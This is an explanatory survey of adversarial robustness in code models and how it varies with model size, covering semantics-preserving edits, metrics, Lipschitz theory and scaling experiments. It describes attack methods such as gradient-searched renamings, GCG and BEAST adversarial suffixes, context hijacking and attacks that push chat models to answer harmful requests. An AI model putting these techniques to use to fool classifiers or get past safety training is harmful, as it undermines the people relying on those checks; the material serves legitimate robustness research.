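# Model size and adversarial robustness in neural models of source and binary code

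## Code models, small edits and measures of robustness

A code model is a neural network that reads or writes program code. Programmers use such models to complete functions, repair bugs and find duplicated code, and security analysts use them to recognise known functions inside compiled software. Many code models can change their answer when someone edits a program without changing its behaviour. Whether this weakness grows or shrinks as models get larger is still an open question, because published results conflict. Some of the disagreement comes from the models themselves, but a good part comes from what researchers edit, how hard they search for a damaging edit and how they measure the damage.

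Here is a short Python function that adds up a list of prices.

```
def total(prices):
    result = 0
    for price in prices:
        result = result + price
    return result
```

Here it is again after two edits.

```
def total(prices):
    color = 0
    unused = 7
    for price in prices:
        color = color + price
    return color
```

Suppose someone takes a function that totals a list of prices, renames the variable `result` to `color`, and adds a line that stores a number the function never uses. The function still returns the same total for any list. A programmer would see this at once, but a model may not. *Adversarial Robustness for Code* (Bielik and Vechev, 2020) gives an example from type inference, the task of predicting whether each part of a program holds a number, a piece of text or something else. In a function whose parameter `hex` holds text, a model correctly predicts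 that the call `hex.substring(1)` also returns text. When the parameter is renamed `color`, the model labels it a number and the result of the call a true-or-false value, each with a confidence of 0.9, so the correct prediction evidently depended partly on the old name.

### What a code model takes in

Nearly all current code models are transformers, the kind of network behind today's chatbots. A tokeniser first splits the program text into tokens, which are words, symbols or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's list with information from other tokens' lists, in proportions that the model computes from their content. A positional encoding represents each token's position in the text. Training sets the model's parameters, which are the numbers that govern these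 calculations, and the model's size is the number of parameters. The list of numbers that the model produces for a whole piece of code is called an embedding, and a good model gives similar embeddings to similar code.

Both edits to the price function disturb this process at the start. The renaming replaces a token in four places, and the extra line moves every later token further from the beginning.

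Encoder models turn code into an embedding, which a small added component uses to make a prediction. The best known, CodeBERT, has 125 million parameters and takes up 481 megabytes of storage (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2023, *Robustness, Security, Privacy, Explainability, Efficiency, and Usability of Large Language Models*). Generative models write code one token at a time and commonly have billions of parameters. He, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *Invariant Pretraining for Robust Code Representations* that encoders of CodeBERT's size can match or beat generative models of 7 to 15 billion parameters at finding programs that do the same job and at sorting programs by task, and that they need far fewer resources to run. But encoders and generators differ in much more than size, so a gap in robustness between them is weak evidence of how much size contributed.

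Source code is the text that programmers write, and binary code is the machine instructions that a compiler makes from it. A binary gives a model less information, partly because software makers often strip out the function names and variable types. One source file can also yield quite different binaries depending on the processor, the compiler and the optimisation level (Uhm, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Fool Me If You Can*). The usual task is binary code similarity detection, or deciding whether two compiled functions come from the same source code. Renaming a local variable normally doesn't change a stripped binary, so edits to binaries have to change the instructions themselves.

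### Edits that leave behaviour unchanged

In research on images, an attacker may make only changes too faint for people to notice. Code doesn't allow such faint changes, because even replacing one name is a discrete step. Bielik and Vechev argue that this step disrupts a model far more than a slight shift in a pixel's value. Researchers therefore require instead that the edited program compute what the original computed. The main kinds of semantics-preserving edit are listed below, each with the condition that makes it safe.

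| Edit | Example | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming | `result` becomes `color` | Every occurrence changes, and the new name is not already in use |
| Dead code | A new line `unused = 7`, or a loop that runs zero times | Nothing later depends on it |
| Comments and layout | A new comment or blank line | The language ignores it |
| Restructured control flow | A `for` loop becomes a `while` loop; the branches of an `if` trade places and its condition flips | No `continue` statement in the loop body |
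| Rewritten expression | `x += 1` becomes `x = x + 1` | `x` is a plain number |
| Instruction substitution (binary) | `mov rax, 0` becomes `xor rax, rax` | No later instruction reads the status flags that `xor` alters |

The conditions are easy to get wrong. In C or Java, `continue` inside a `for` loop jumps to the step that advances the counter. Rewriting it as a `while` loop moves that step to the end of the body, where `continue` skips it, so the loop may run forever. He and colleagues check for this case. Their tool also replaces `x += e` with `x = x + e` in Python, even though the first extends an existing list in place and the second builds a new one, which can affect other parts of the program. They call this a heuristic and justify it by saying that the competition programs in their data mostly handle plain numbers.

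Some popular edits preserve meaning only if the term is defined loosely. *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code* (Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model that correctly names a Java method `indexOfTarget` but names it `search` after some logging statements are added. The method still returns the same value, but the program now prints extra text. *ReCode* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark for code generation, also edits the English description of the task, with typos, synonyms and changes of tense. Five annotators compared samples of original and edited prompts, and a majority judged the meaning exactly the same for 90% of the pairs. For the other 10%, the edit may have changed the task enough that a different answer is correct.

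Binaries allow a different set of edits. Besides substituting instructions, Uhm and colleagues reorder instructions that do not depend on one another, swap the registers that hold intermediate values, move whole blocks of code, and insert junk code. They also use control-flow flattening, which breaks a function into pieces and routes execution through one central switch, so that the layout no longer shows the original order of steps. These edits take a lot of work without the source code, and one set of them ran past a two-hour limit on 23 of the 620 binaries.

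### Random edits, repeated edits and searched attacks

The mildest test makes one random edit and checks the model's answer once. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) replace the names in small Python functions with names drawn at random from popular projects, then ask a model what each function returns. The accuracy of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, fell from 99% to 76%, while that of Google's Gemini 3 Pro fell only from 99% to 98%. Neither company discloses its model's size, so the difference cannot be related to parameter count, but the results show that renaming alone still sharply reduced the accuracy of at least one leading model, but not all of them.

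ReCode uses a harder test. For each prompt and each type of edit, it generates five random versions and gives the model credit only if it solves all five. This repetition alone lowers scores substantially. A model that solves each edited version with probability 0.9, independently of the rest, would solve all five 59% of the time and all ten of a set of ten 35% of the time. Real failures tend to cluster on the same prompts, which reduces the effect but does not eliminate it. *CodeFort* (2024), a paper on training code models to resist such edits, uses ten versions. ReCode's summary figures also pool several types of edit, so credit for robustness to changes in the description requires success on five versions of each of ten edits, or fifty in all. These figures cannot be compared with a score from a single random renaming.

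An adversarial attack goes further and searches for the edit that does the most harm. Ramakrishnan and colleagues define an adversary who may make *k* edits in sequence. For a program *x* with correct answer *y*, and a model with parameters *w*, the adversary looks for

max over *q* in *Q*ₖ of *L*(*w*, *q*(*x*), *y*)

where *Q*ₖ is the set of all permitted sequences of *k* edits and *L* is the loss, a number that rises as the model's answer gets worse. Trying every sequence with every possible new name would take far too long. Their method tries the sequences one by one but leaves blanks where a name or a piece of text has to go, and then fills the blanks by following the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input raises the loss fastest.

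Searching for the most damaging version of an edit lowers a model's score more than picking one at random, provided the edit leaves something to choose. One of their models, a pre-transformer recurrent network, scored 37.8 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. A single renaming of a local variable lowered that score by 0.3 points when the name was random and by 2.2 when it was found by search. Wrapping code in an error handler lowered it by 2.5 points at random and 9.4 with search. Unrolling a loop, which involves no free choice of words, did not lower it in either case.

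How well an attacker can search depends on their access to the model. A white-box attacker knows the model's parameters and can compute gradients, while a black-box attacker cannot. *A Survey on Adversarial Machine Learning for Code Data* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) divides black-box attacks into two kinds. In the first, attackers build an attack on their own surrogate model and hope that it transfers to the target. In the second, they query the target and see either its confidence scores or only its final answers. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer, while a targeted one needs a particular wrong answer. In binary code similarity detection, Uhm and colleagues expect it to be fairly easy to make two matching functions look different, and harder to make malicious code pass for an unrelated harmless function.

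Larger models tend to be less accessible, which complicates any comparison. Anyone can download CodeBERT and compute its gradients, but outsiders can only query the largest commercial models. If an attack works well on CodeBERT and poorly on a commercial model, the larger model may be more robust, or the attack may have been weaker because the attacker couldn't compute gradients.

### Counting the damage

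Let *A* be the share of test items that a model gets right on the original programs, and *B* the share it gets right after the edits. Then *B* is the accuracy under attack, *A* − *B* is the absolute drop, and (*A* − *B*)/*A* is the relative drop. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack achieves its goal. For an untargeted attack, this rate equals the relative drop if the attacker starts only from inputs that the model gets right and no edit turns a wrong answer right. The share of flipped answers is the share of all items whose answers change from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

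These measures can rank two models in opposite orders. Suppose a small model solves 20 of 100 tasks and fails 6 of those after the edits, while a large model solves 60 and fails 15 of those. Suppose neither model solves any edited task that it failed in its original form.

| Measure | Small model | Large model | Sturdier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack | 14% | 45% | Large |
| Relative drop | 30% | 25% | Large |
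| Absolute drop | 6 points | 15 points | Small |
| Flipped answers | 6% | 15% | Small |

This table could be used to support either the claim that larger models are more fragile or the claim that they are more robust. Absolute drop favours weak models, since a model that solves 20 tasks can lose at most 20, and a model that solves none can lose none. Relative drop corrects for that, but it still measures the effect of the edits on different tasks for each model. The small model's 20 are probably the easy ones, and the large model's 60 probably include many that it only just solves. Even if the large model initially solves all 20 of the small model's tasks, it could lose anywhere from 0 to 15 of them under the edits and produce the same totals. A fairer comparison would use only the tasks that both models solve before the edits.

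Such conflicts occur in real data, and between models of the same size. ReCode tests two generative models, CodeGen and InCoder, in versions of about 6 billion parameters. When Wang and colleagues altered function names, the Python version of CodeGen still solved 14.6% of the tasks in one test set, and InCoder solved 9.8%. But CodeGen had lost 44% of its original accuracy, and InCoder 36%. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting all the measures together.

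The names of the measures can also be misleading. ReCode's "Robust Drop" is a relative drop, but Spiess and colleagues use the same name for an absolute one, which they write as a negative number when accuracy falls. The formula for attack success rate in *Security of Language Models for Code* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) is for backdoor attacks, in which someone has tampered with the model during training, and does not apply to edits made after training.

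The size of a measured drop also depends on what counts as a correct answer. *HEJ-Robust* (2026), a benchmark for program repair, scores models by Pass@10, which counts a bug as fixed if at least one of ten proposed repairs passes the tests, and by CodeBLEU, which measures how closely a repair resembles a reference solution in wording, syntax and data flow. Renaming local variables cut Pass@10 by 50.5% to 57.3%, while CodeBLEU hardly changed. A repair with one wrong operator can be almost identical to the reference and still fail its tests, so a study that relied on resemblance alone would have found these models robust.

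### What changes along with parameter count

Even with a sound measure of robustness, comparing a small model with a large one rarely isolates the effect of size, because developers usually change other things along with the parameter count, most obviously the training data. CodeGen was more accurate under edits than other 6-billion-parameter models, a difference that size could not explain. Wang and colleagues suggested that the cause was CodeGen's more varied training data, but they did not test this.

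Further training after the first round matters at least as much. The renaming test by Spiess and colleagues includes three models of 14 billion parameters. The accuracy of the base version of Qwen2.5, which was trained only to continue text, fell from 22.5% to 16.0%, a relative drop of 29%. The version with instruction tuning, which is extra training in following requests, fell from 48.9% to 47.0%, a relative drop of 4%. NVIDIA's Nemotron, which has extra training in reasoning about code, fell from 68.6% to 66.1%, also a relative drop of 4%. Under edits to the structure of the code, however, the base model improved to 27.5% and Nemotron fell to 57.9%, a relative drop of 16%. Differences this large between models with the same number of parameters could easily hide an effect of size or be mistaken for one.

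Models of different sizes may also differ in numerical precision. GPT-5 Nano, which OpenAI markets as a smaller model, lost 3 points under renaming, while GPT-5.2 lost 23. Spiess and colleagues suspect that Nano stores its parameters in a coarser format, which makes it less sensitive to small changes. This is a guess about a closed model, and the result is weak evidence that small size itself makes a model more robust.

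Models also differ in their tokenisers and context length, the amount of code a model can process at once. Among the binary models that Uhm and colleagues test, BinShot treats each instruction as one token and accepts up to 256 tokens, while Trex splits an instruction into its operation and operands and accepts up to 250. The same function therefore reaches Trex's limit sooner, and a given amount of junk code can push more of the real function past that limit.

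Positional encoding is the last of these factors that vary along with model size. CodeBERT marks each token's absolute position, while CodeGen uses a rotary encoding, which depends on the distance between tokens. Inserting a useless line near the top of a function changes the absolute position of every later token but not the distances among those tokens. There is therefore some reason to expect the encoding to affect robustness whatever the model's size, and a comparison of CodeBERT with CodeGen would not separate its effect from that of size.

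## What theory predicts about capacity and fragility

Theorists can vary a model's parameter count while holding everything else fixed, which is rarely possible in experiments on real models. But their theorems differ on whether size helps or hurts robustness. Some show that a model needs very many parameters to be robust, while others show how sensitivity can build up as a model gets deeper. Most also assume that inputs can change by tiny amounts, which is true of pixels but not of program text.

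### The Lipschitz constant

Theorists usually measure fragility by the Lipschitz constant, which is the furthest a function's output can move per unit of change in its input. In the definition given by Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, it is the smallest number *K* such that, for every pair of inputs *x* and *x*′,

distance from *f*(*x*) to *f*(*x*′) ≤ *K* × distance from *x* to *x*′

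The function 2*x* has a constant of 2. The exponential function has none, because it keeps getting steeper.

Suppose a model flags a program as malicious when its score is above zero, and gives one program a score of 0.5. If *K* is 1, an attacker has to move the input by at least 0.5 to remove the flag, whatever the attack method. If *K* is 10, a move of 0.05 might be enough, but it might not, because *K* is set by the model's steepest spot, which may not be near this program. *K* therefore measures worst-case sensitivity, and a model with a large *K* may still withstand random edits well.

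The constant also depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying every score by 100 multiplies *K* by 100 but changes no decision. Von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) raise this problem in *The Price of Robustness*. Comparing two models' constants means little without accounting for the gaps between each model's scores.

### The universal law of robustness

In 2021 Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, known as the universal law of robustness. If a model with *p* parameters fits *n* noisy examples, each made up of *d* numbers, its constant must be at least about

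√(*nd*/*p*)

"Fitting" here means bringing the training error below the noise level of the labels, which requires memorising some of the noise. With a million examples of a thousand numbers each, *nd* is 10⁹, and the bound is 10 for a model with 10 million parameters and 1 for a model with a billion. In the usual set-up, the inputs have a length of about 1 and the labels lie between −1 and 1. A constant of 10 would then let the output change from −1 to 1 when the input moves by 0.2, while a constant of 1 would require a move of 2. Fitting the examples smoothly takes about *d* times as many parameters as the roughly *n* needed to fit them at all.

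The proof is a counting argument. In high dimensions, a smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs, so it can hardly fit the random noise in the labels. A given function with constant *L* fits the noise with probability roughly e^(−*nd*/*L*²). A model with *p* parameters can represent roughly e^*p* noticeably different functions, so *p* must be at least about *nd*/*L*² for any of them to fit the noise. Solving for *L* gives the law.

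The figures of 10 and 1 show how the bound scales, but its actual size can be far smaller. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) uses explicit constants, which lower the bound for Gaussian inputs and 10 million parameters from 10 to at most about 0.01.

The law requires that the labels contain noise, the parameters stay within a bounded range, and the output vary smoothly with the parameters. The inputs must also satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any function with a small Lipschitz constant stays close to its average on nearly all of them. Gaussian data meet this condition, as do points spread evenly over a sphere. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops this condition, but its bound loses the factor *d* and becomes about √(*n*/*p*). In the example with 10 million parameters, the bound is 0.3 instead of 10. Peter keeps the full rate under a weaker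 condition than isoperimetry, provided that the parameter count, multiplied by a logarithmic factor, is no more than about 61 times the number of examples.

Even when all the conditions hold, the law gives only a lower bound on the constant. A model with a billion parameters could have a constant of 1 or 1,000, because training may not produce the smoothness that its size allows. Peter cites a 2023 analysis by Bombari and colleagues in which one simplified kind of network, with a random first layer that training never changes, stays fragile however many parameters it has. Another kind in the analysis reaches the smoothness that the law permits once *p* is about *nd*.

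Von Berg and colleagues extend the law to classifiers, whose outputs jump from one label to another. They replace the Lipschitz constant with the average distance from an input to the nearest input that the model labels differently. A classifier that fits noisy data with about *n* parameters must have a small average distance, and a large distance again requires about *nd* parameters. In their experiments on small images of digits and objects, the distance grew as the networks got wider. They tested image networks, but they consider the theorem well suited to transformers because it doesn't need a finite Lipschitz constant.

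### Depth and self-attention

The theoretical case that larger models are more fragile starts with depth. The Lipschitz constant of a stack of layers is at most the product of the layers' constants. If each layer can stretch a difference between inputs by a factor of at most 1.1, the bound is about 3 for 12 layers and about 97 for 48.

Such products can greatly overstate the real sensitivity. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the bound for the pair is 4, yet together they leave every input unchanged. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) includes a bound of (*BN*)^(*L*+1) for *L* + 1 layers of width *N* with parameters no larger than *B*. For 13 layers of width 768 and *B* = 1, this exceeds 10³⁷, too loose to distinguish a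 robust model from a fragile one. Bombari and Mondelli also derive a bound that grows exponentially with depth in *Towards Understanding the Word Sensitivity of Attention Layers* (2024), for fully connected networks with random weights. They attribute the exponential growth to their worst-case method, and their measurements on networks of 2, 4 and 8 layers suggest a milder effect.

Self-attention, the step in which a transformer passes information between tokens, has no finite Lipschitz constant, meaning that there is no upper limit on how fast its output can change as its input changes. Kim and colleagues prove this using a token whose values are all zero. This token gives equal weight to every token in the sequence, so its output is their average. If its values move slightly away from zero, the weights shift towards some tokens and away from others, and the output changes at a rate that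 grows with the variance of the tokens. When the other tokens are single numbers near 10 and −10, the variance is about 100, and when they are near 100 and −100, it is about 10,000. The rate has no upper limit because the variance can be arbitrarily large.

Working transformers don't receive such extreme values, because normalisation layers rescale each token's values before attention uses them. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, show that when input values are bounded, the constant of an attention layer grows at most with the square root of the sequence length. In BERT and GPT-2, they measured growth closer to the fourth root on ordinary text, and they also constructed inputs that reached the square root. Going from 100 tokens to 1,600 would therefore roughly double the constant on ordinary text and quadruple it in the worst case. This growth depends on input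 length, not parameter count, so it could matter for code models of any size when an attacker lengthens the input by inserting dead code.

### Width, initialisation and adversarial training

Parameter count depends on both width, the number of units in each layer, and depth, the number of layers, and the two can have opposite effects on robustness. In *Robustness in deep learning*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022) study how much a fully connected network's output changes on average when its input shifts slightly in a random direction. They mostly assume "lazy" training, in which the parameters barely move from their random starting values. As width increases, their bound on the average output change rises, then falls, and finally levels off. Taken literally, the formula peaks at a width of half the cube of the depth, which is 864 for 12 layers and 55,296 for 48. So a wider network could be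 more or less robust than a narrower one, depending on how deep both are.

The effect of depth depends on the initialisation, the rule for drawing the random starting values of the parameters. Adding layers worsens the bound under He initialisation but improves it exponentially under LeCun initialisation, which halves the variance of those values in most layers. For a 12-layer network, the improvement is a factor of about 32. But the signal also shrinks from layer to layer under LeCun initialisation, so part of this gain may be the same kind of rescaling that changes a Lipschitz constant without changing a decision. For training that moves the parameters substantially, the analysis covers only two-layer networks, where greater width helped.

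Adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked inputs, can reverse the benefit of size. *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training* (Hassani and Javanmard, 2022) analyses a two-layer network in which only the second layer is trained. The network learns a linear rule from noisy examples while an attacker shifts each input by up to a distance ε. Without an attacker, the error is lowest with infinitely many parameters. With ε = 1, the error rises as parameters are added, peaks after they outnumber the examples, and then declines, but it never falls below the error of a model that always predicts zero.

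This is compatible with the universal law, which applies only to models that fit the noise. As Hassani and Javanmard note, a smaller model can leave the noise unfitted and remain smooth. Their strongest attack, a shift of length 1, can move the correct output of the linear rule by a full standard deviation, but the model is still scored against the original answer. Even with no noise, the true rule would then have an error of 1, the same as always predicting zero. A semantics-preserving edit, such as renaming a variable, doesn't change the correct answer, so a code model doesn't face this conflict.

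### Transformers that learn a rule from their prompt

*Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues, 2024) varied depth in actual transformers. Each prompt contained 40 examples of a hidden linear rule, each a list of 20 numbers with its correct output, followed by a new list whose output the model had to predict. An attacker replaced one or more examples, using gradients to find values that would push the prediction to a chosen wrong number. The models all had the same width but ranged from 2 to 16 layers, which gave them 1.7 to 12.7 million parameters. Adding layers did not consistently improve robustness.

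Their analysis of a simpler transformer, with one layer and linear attention, suggests why. Its prediction is a weighted sum of the example outputs, so an attacker can move the prediction to any value by changing one output. Ordinary least squares, the standard statistical method for this task, has a similar weakness. A deeper model would probably remain vulnerable too if the method it learned could not discard outliers. Adversarial training helped much more than depth. Eight-layer models trained against three corrupted examples also became more resistant to attacks on seven.

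The same experiments show that testing a larger model only with attacks built on other models can make it appear more robust than it is. Attacks built on a 3- or 6-layer model usually worked on another model of the same depth with a different random initialization. Attacks transferred poorly between deeper models, although direct attacks on those models still succeeded.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification*, reach a more favourable conclusion about depth. They model each layer of a linear transformer as one step of gradient descent on the examples in the prompt. A well-trained deeper model takes more, smaller steps, so misleading examples shift its answer less. They also tested GPT-2 by repeating the sentence "Rafael Nadal is not good at playing basketball" before asking for Nadal's best sport. The 12-layer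 version switched from tennis to basketball after 2 repetitions, the 24-layer version after 8 and the 36-layer version after 11. These versions differ in width as well as depth.

The type of attack may explain much of the disagreement. Li and colleagues gave every model the same true but distracting statement, while Anwar and colleagues searched for the replacement that most harmed each model. Depth could help against a fixed distraction without helping against an attack tailored to the model. Both studies also change the evidence in the prompt, and a false example in a regression task is closer to a wrong line of code than to a renamed variable.

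### From continuous inputs to program text

Renaming `result` to `color` moves a token's embedding from one fixed point to another, with no valid token in between. The length of this jump varies widely. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the embeddings of a word with and without a leading space are often close together, so a smoothness guarantee can cover a swap between them. Longer jumps fall outside the guarantee. A model's output can also change steeply in the gaps between tokens, where no program lies, or change fairly smoothly and still give a different answer after a long jump.

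One remedy is to measure distance in edits. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence Variations* (2026) replaces the Lipschitz constant with the largest shift in a model's output that a single insertion, deletion or substitution can cause. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) describes a method by Abad Rocamora and colleagues that certifies how many token edits a text classifier can withstand. For code, however, the number of edits is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. Changing `+` to `-` in the price function takes one edit and alters what the function returns, but renaming `result` takes four edits and leaves the function's behavior the same. A model certified for three edits would have to give the same output after the sign change, yet the certificate would not guarantee the same output after the renaming.

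The universal law may also apply to edits. Peter points out that the proof needs only a measure of distance and inputs on which smooth functions stay near their average. If the tokens of a program were statistically independent, standard inequalities would guarantee the second condition, and the number of tokens would replace *d*. But program tokens depend heavily on one another, since names recur and brackets come in pairs, so that condition would need a separate proof.

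The law's prediction depends heavily on how *d* is defined. Suppose someone trains CodeBERT, which has 125 million parameters, on 20,000 labelled functions of 400 tokens each. If *d* is the number of tokens, *nd* is 8 million, so CodeBERT already has far more parameters than the law requires for smoothness, and the law gives no reason to expect a larger model to do better. If *d* counts all 768 numbers in each token's embedding, *nd* is about 6 billion, and a larger model could in principle be smoother. The classifier version of the law has a further problem, because its sharpest form assumes that one can move continuously from any input to any other. Without that assumption, about *n*√*d* parameters might be enough.

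The law probably does not apply to the pretraining of large models. Peter shows that fitting data below the noise level takes a number of parameters roughly proportional to the number of examples, and large models usually pretrain on many more tokens than they have parameters. By contrast, Von Berg and colleagues describe current language models as large enough to bring their training loss close to zero.

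Some recent theory starts from discrete inputs. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, study strings of zeros and ones and define sensitivity as the number of single-symbol flips that change the output. If the task is to say whether a string has an even number of ones, every flip changes the answer. If the task is to say whether ones are in the majority, a flip matters only when the count is nearly tied. They prove that a transformer with random parameters almost surely ignores every single flip on at least some strings. For sufficiently long strings of length *N*, the number of such strings is at least about

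*N*^((*D*−1)/(2*L*) − 5)

where *D* is the width and *L* the number of layers. Here width and depth pull in opposite directions. With a width of 768, the exponent is about 27 for 12 layers and 3 for 48, while doubling the width of the 12-layer model raises it to 59.

The guarantee is weak, though. For strings of 1,000 symbols, an exponent of 27 gives 10⁸¹ insensitive strings out of roughly 10³⁰¹. In experiments, Kövér and colleagues found a much stronger bias towards low sensitivity, which persisted after training. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) offers an explanation. Transformers can represent highly sensitive functions, but only at isolated parameter settings, and a tiny change to those settings usually produces a much less sensitive function. The two papers differ on a simple task whose answer depends only on the first symbol. The earlier one reports that transformers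 learn it well, and the later one proves that they cannot for long enough inputs. Both can be right if practical inputs are too short for the proof to apply. That possibility makes it hard to say how much the formula predicts about real code models.

Low sensitivity is also not always what a code model needs. Bombari and Mondelli compare how strongly one changed token can affect a fully connected layer and an attention layer, both with random weights. In the fully connected layer, the largest possible effect is inversely proportional to the square root of the input's length. In the attention layer, it need not shrink as inputs get longer, provided the embeddings are large enough relative to the length, because many tokens can shift nearly all their attention to the changed one. They regard this as a strength, since one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. A code model likewise has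 to respond when `<` becomes `<=`, but not when `result` is renamed `color`. Both edits change just a few tokens, so a model can learn to treat them differently only from its training data.

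## Experiments that change model size and hold the rest nearly fixed

To isolate the effect of size, researchers need to directly attack each of several models that differ in parameter count but share a design, training recipe and training data. The best experiment of this kind used models of ordinary text. Size alone made those models more robust on some tasks but not others, although larger models learned more from each adversarial example when trained to resist attacks. For code, the closest evidence comes from compressing existing models, which changes more than their size.

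### Text classifiers of many sizes

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, studied Pythia, a family of ten models all trained on the same 300 billion tokens of text. They replaced each model's output layer with one that chooses between two labels, which left models of 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and then trained each on 20,000 labelled examples per task. Since the data stayed the same, a consistent difference between two Pythia models should come from their size, or from the width and depth that determine it. Howe and colleagues repeated much of the work with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. That comparison isolates size less well because, by their estimate, the smallest Qwen2.5 model was trained on 18 trillion tokens and the larger ones on about 10.5 trillion.

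The models had six tasks. Four were to judge whether an email is spam, whether a film review is positive, which of two chatbot conversations is more helpful, and which of two is more harmless. The other two were small puzzles that asked whether two passwords match and which of two words is longer.

All three attacks add a short string of tokens after the text. The string leaves the correct answer unchanged, just as adding a comment to a function leaves its behaviour unchanged. The simplest attack tries random strings of ten tokens until one works or the budget runs out. GCG, a white-box attack, starts from an arbitrary string of ten tokens. At each step it uses the gradient to shortlist replacements for single tokens, tries 128 of them and keeps the best. BEAST, a black-box attack, builds a string of 25 tokens one at a time, keeping the seven best candidates as it goes. The attack success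 rate is measured only on examples that the model classified correctly before the attack.

On film reviews, ten steps of the GCG attack fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million, and on the word-length puzzle size made no visible difference. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on film reviews and harmlessness but not on spam, and there was no clear trend on helpfulness. Results with the BEAST attack were similarly mixed.

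The spam result deserves the most weight because the smallest Pythia model was 98% accurate before the attack and the largest 99%, so the two were attacked on nearly the same emails. This avoids comparing models on different tasks. Accuracy before the attack differed more on film reviews, at 86% for the smallest model and 95.5% for the largest. On helpfulness, both scored about 61%, not far above guessing, so an attack mostly changes unreliable predictions. These uneven results are compatible with the universal law of robustness, which doesn't guarantee that a large model will be smooth.

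Attacks on models of different sizes can be compared by total computation as well as by number of steps. Each step requires running the model, so a step against the largest Pythia model takes roughly 1,500 times as much computation as a step against the smallest. Larger Pythia and Qwen2.5 models always took more total computation to attack. Larger Pythia models also needed more steps, while Qwen2.5 models of different sizes needed about the same number. Howe and colleagues also divided the computation used in each attack by the computation used to pretrain the target. As this ratio increased, attack success usually rose more slowly against larger models, but there were exceptions. Under BEAST on spam, it rose faster against larger models in both families.

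Pretraining data may explain part of the unevenness. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2021) compared vision transformers of 86, 307 and 632 million parameters. Larger models were more robust to blur, noise and other ordinary corruptions when pretraining used 300 million images, but not when it used 1.3 million. Against a single-step gradient attack, robustness rose fairly steadily with size, but against a stronger eight-step attack the gains tapered off beyond about 300 million parameters. These attack tests excluded the largest model because it takes images of a different resolution.

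Language models don't show the same interaction between model size and training data. Qwen2.5 was trained on far more text than Pythia, yet robustness differed less between its model sizes. Howe and colleagues attribute this partly to Qwen2.5's narrower range of sizes. They also suspect that its training data, much of which larger models had generated, played a role, but they did not test that explanation.

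They also ran one test on generated text, in which the attacker tried to make Qwen2.5 chat models answer harmful requests. Robustness rose steadily as model size increased from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. These models had already had safety training, and Howe and colleagues think the larger ones gained more from it. Before the attack, the smallest model refused only 56% of the requests and the largest refused 98%. The test used only the requests that each model had refused. For the smallest model, these were probably the ones it found easiest to refuse, so the true advantage of size may be larger than the measured one.

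### Adversarial training and size

To test that idea, Howe and colleagues trained their classifiers against GCG in repeated rounds. In each round, they ran the attack on 200 more examples against the current model and added the results to a pool. They then trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from both that pool and clean text. They raised the attack from 8 steps to 64 as the model improved, because a weak attack soon stopped finding anything to train on.

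Five rounds cut the attack success rate on several tasks from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought models of all sizes below 5%. Larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer attacked examples, to reach a given level of robustness. But each round took so much more computation for a large model that the total was higher. Larger models are therefore more efficient to train only when attacked examples are scarcer than computing power.

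Adversarial training improved models of all sizes at similar rates. Models that started with an advantage kept it, but the gap between sizes did not widen. Accuracy on clean text usually held steady or rose. In the simplified network that Hassani and Javanmard analysed, by contrast, adversarial training could make extra parameters harmful. One likely reason for the difference is that the added tokens don't change the correct answer.

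A defence is more useful if it also works against attacks that were not in the training. The effect of size here depended on how the new attack differed:

| Training attack | Test attack | Effect of size |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, at the end of the text | BEAST, at the end | Every size improved, with no clear advantage for large models |
| Random tokens, at the end | GCG, at the end | Small models gained more |
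| GCG, at the end | GCG, nine-tenths of the way through | Large models kept most of their robustness, and some small ones stopped improving |
| GCG, at the end | GCG, at the start | No size resisted the attack reliably |

The second row is less favourable to small models than it looks. The success rate of attacks on them fell from above 95% to below 75%, so they were still very easy to fool. The last row matters more for code, because an attacker can put a useless line almost anywhere in a function. A code model trained only on useless lines at the end might fail when the same lines come first, however large it is. Howe and colleagues ran that test only once for each model, because it takes a lot of compute. They also used text, so the parallel with code is a guess.

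They then asked whether attackers or defenders gain more when both use more computation. For each model, they plotted the computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate against the computation used for adversarial training. On logarithmic scales, the slope was below 1 for every model size. If the slope were 0.5, for example, doubling the computation used for adversarial training would increase the computation the attacker needs by only 41%. At any fixed size, then, the attacker has the advantage when both sides double their computation.

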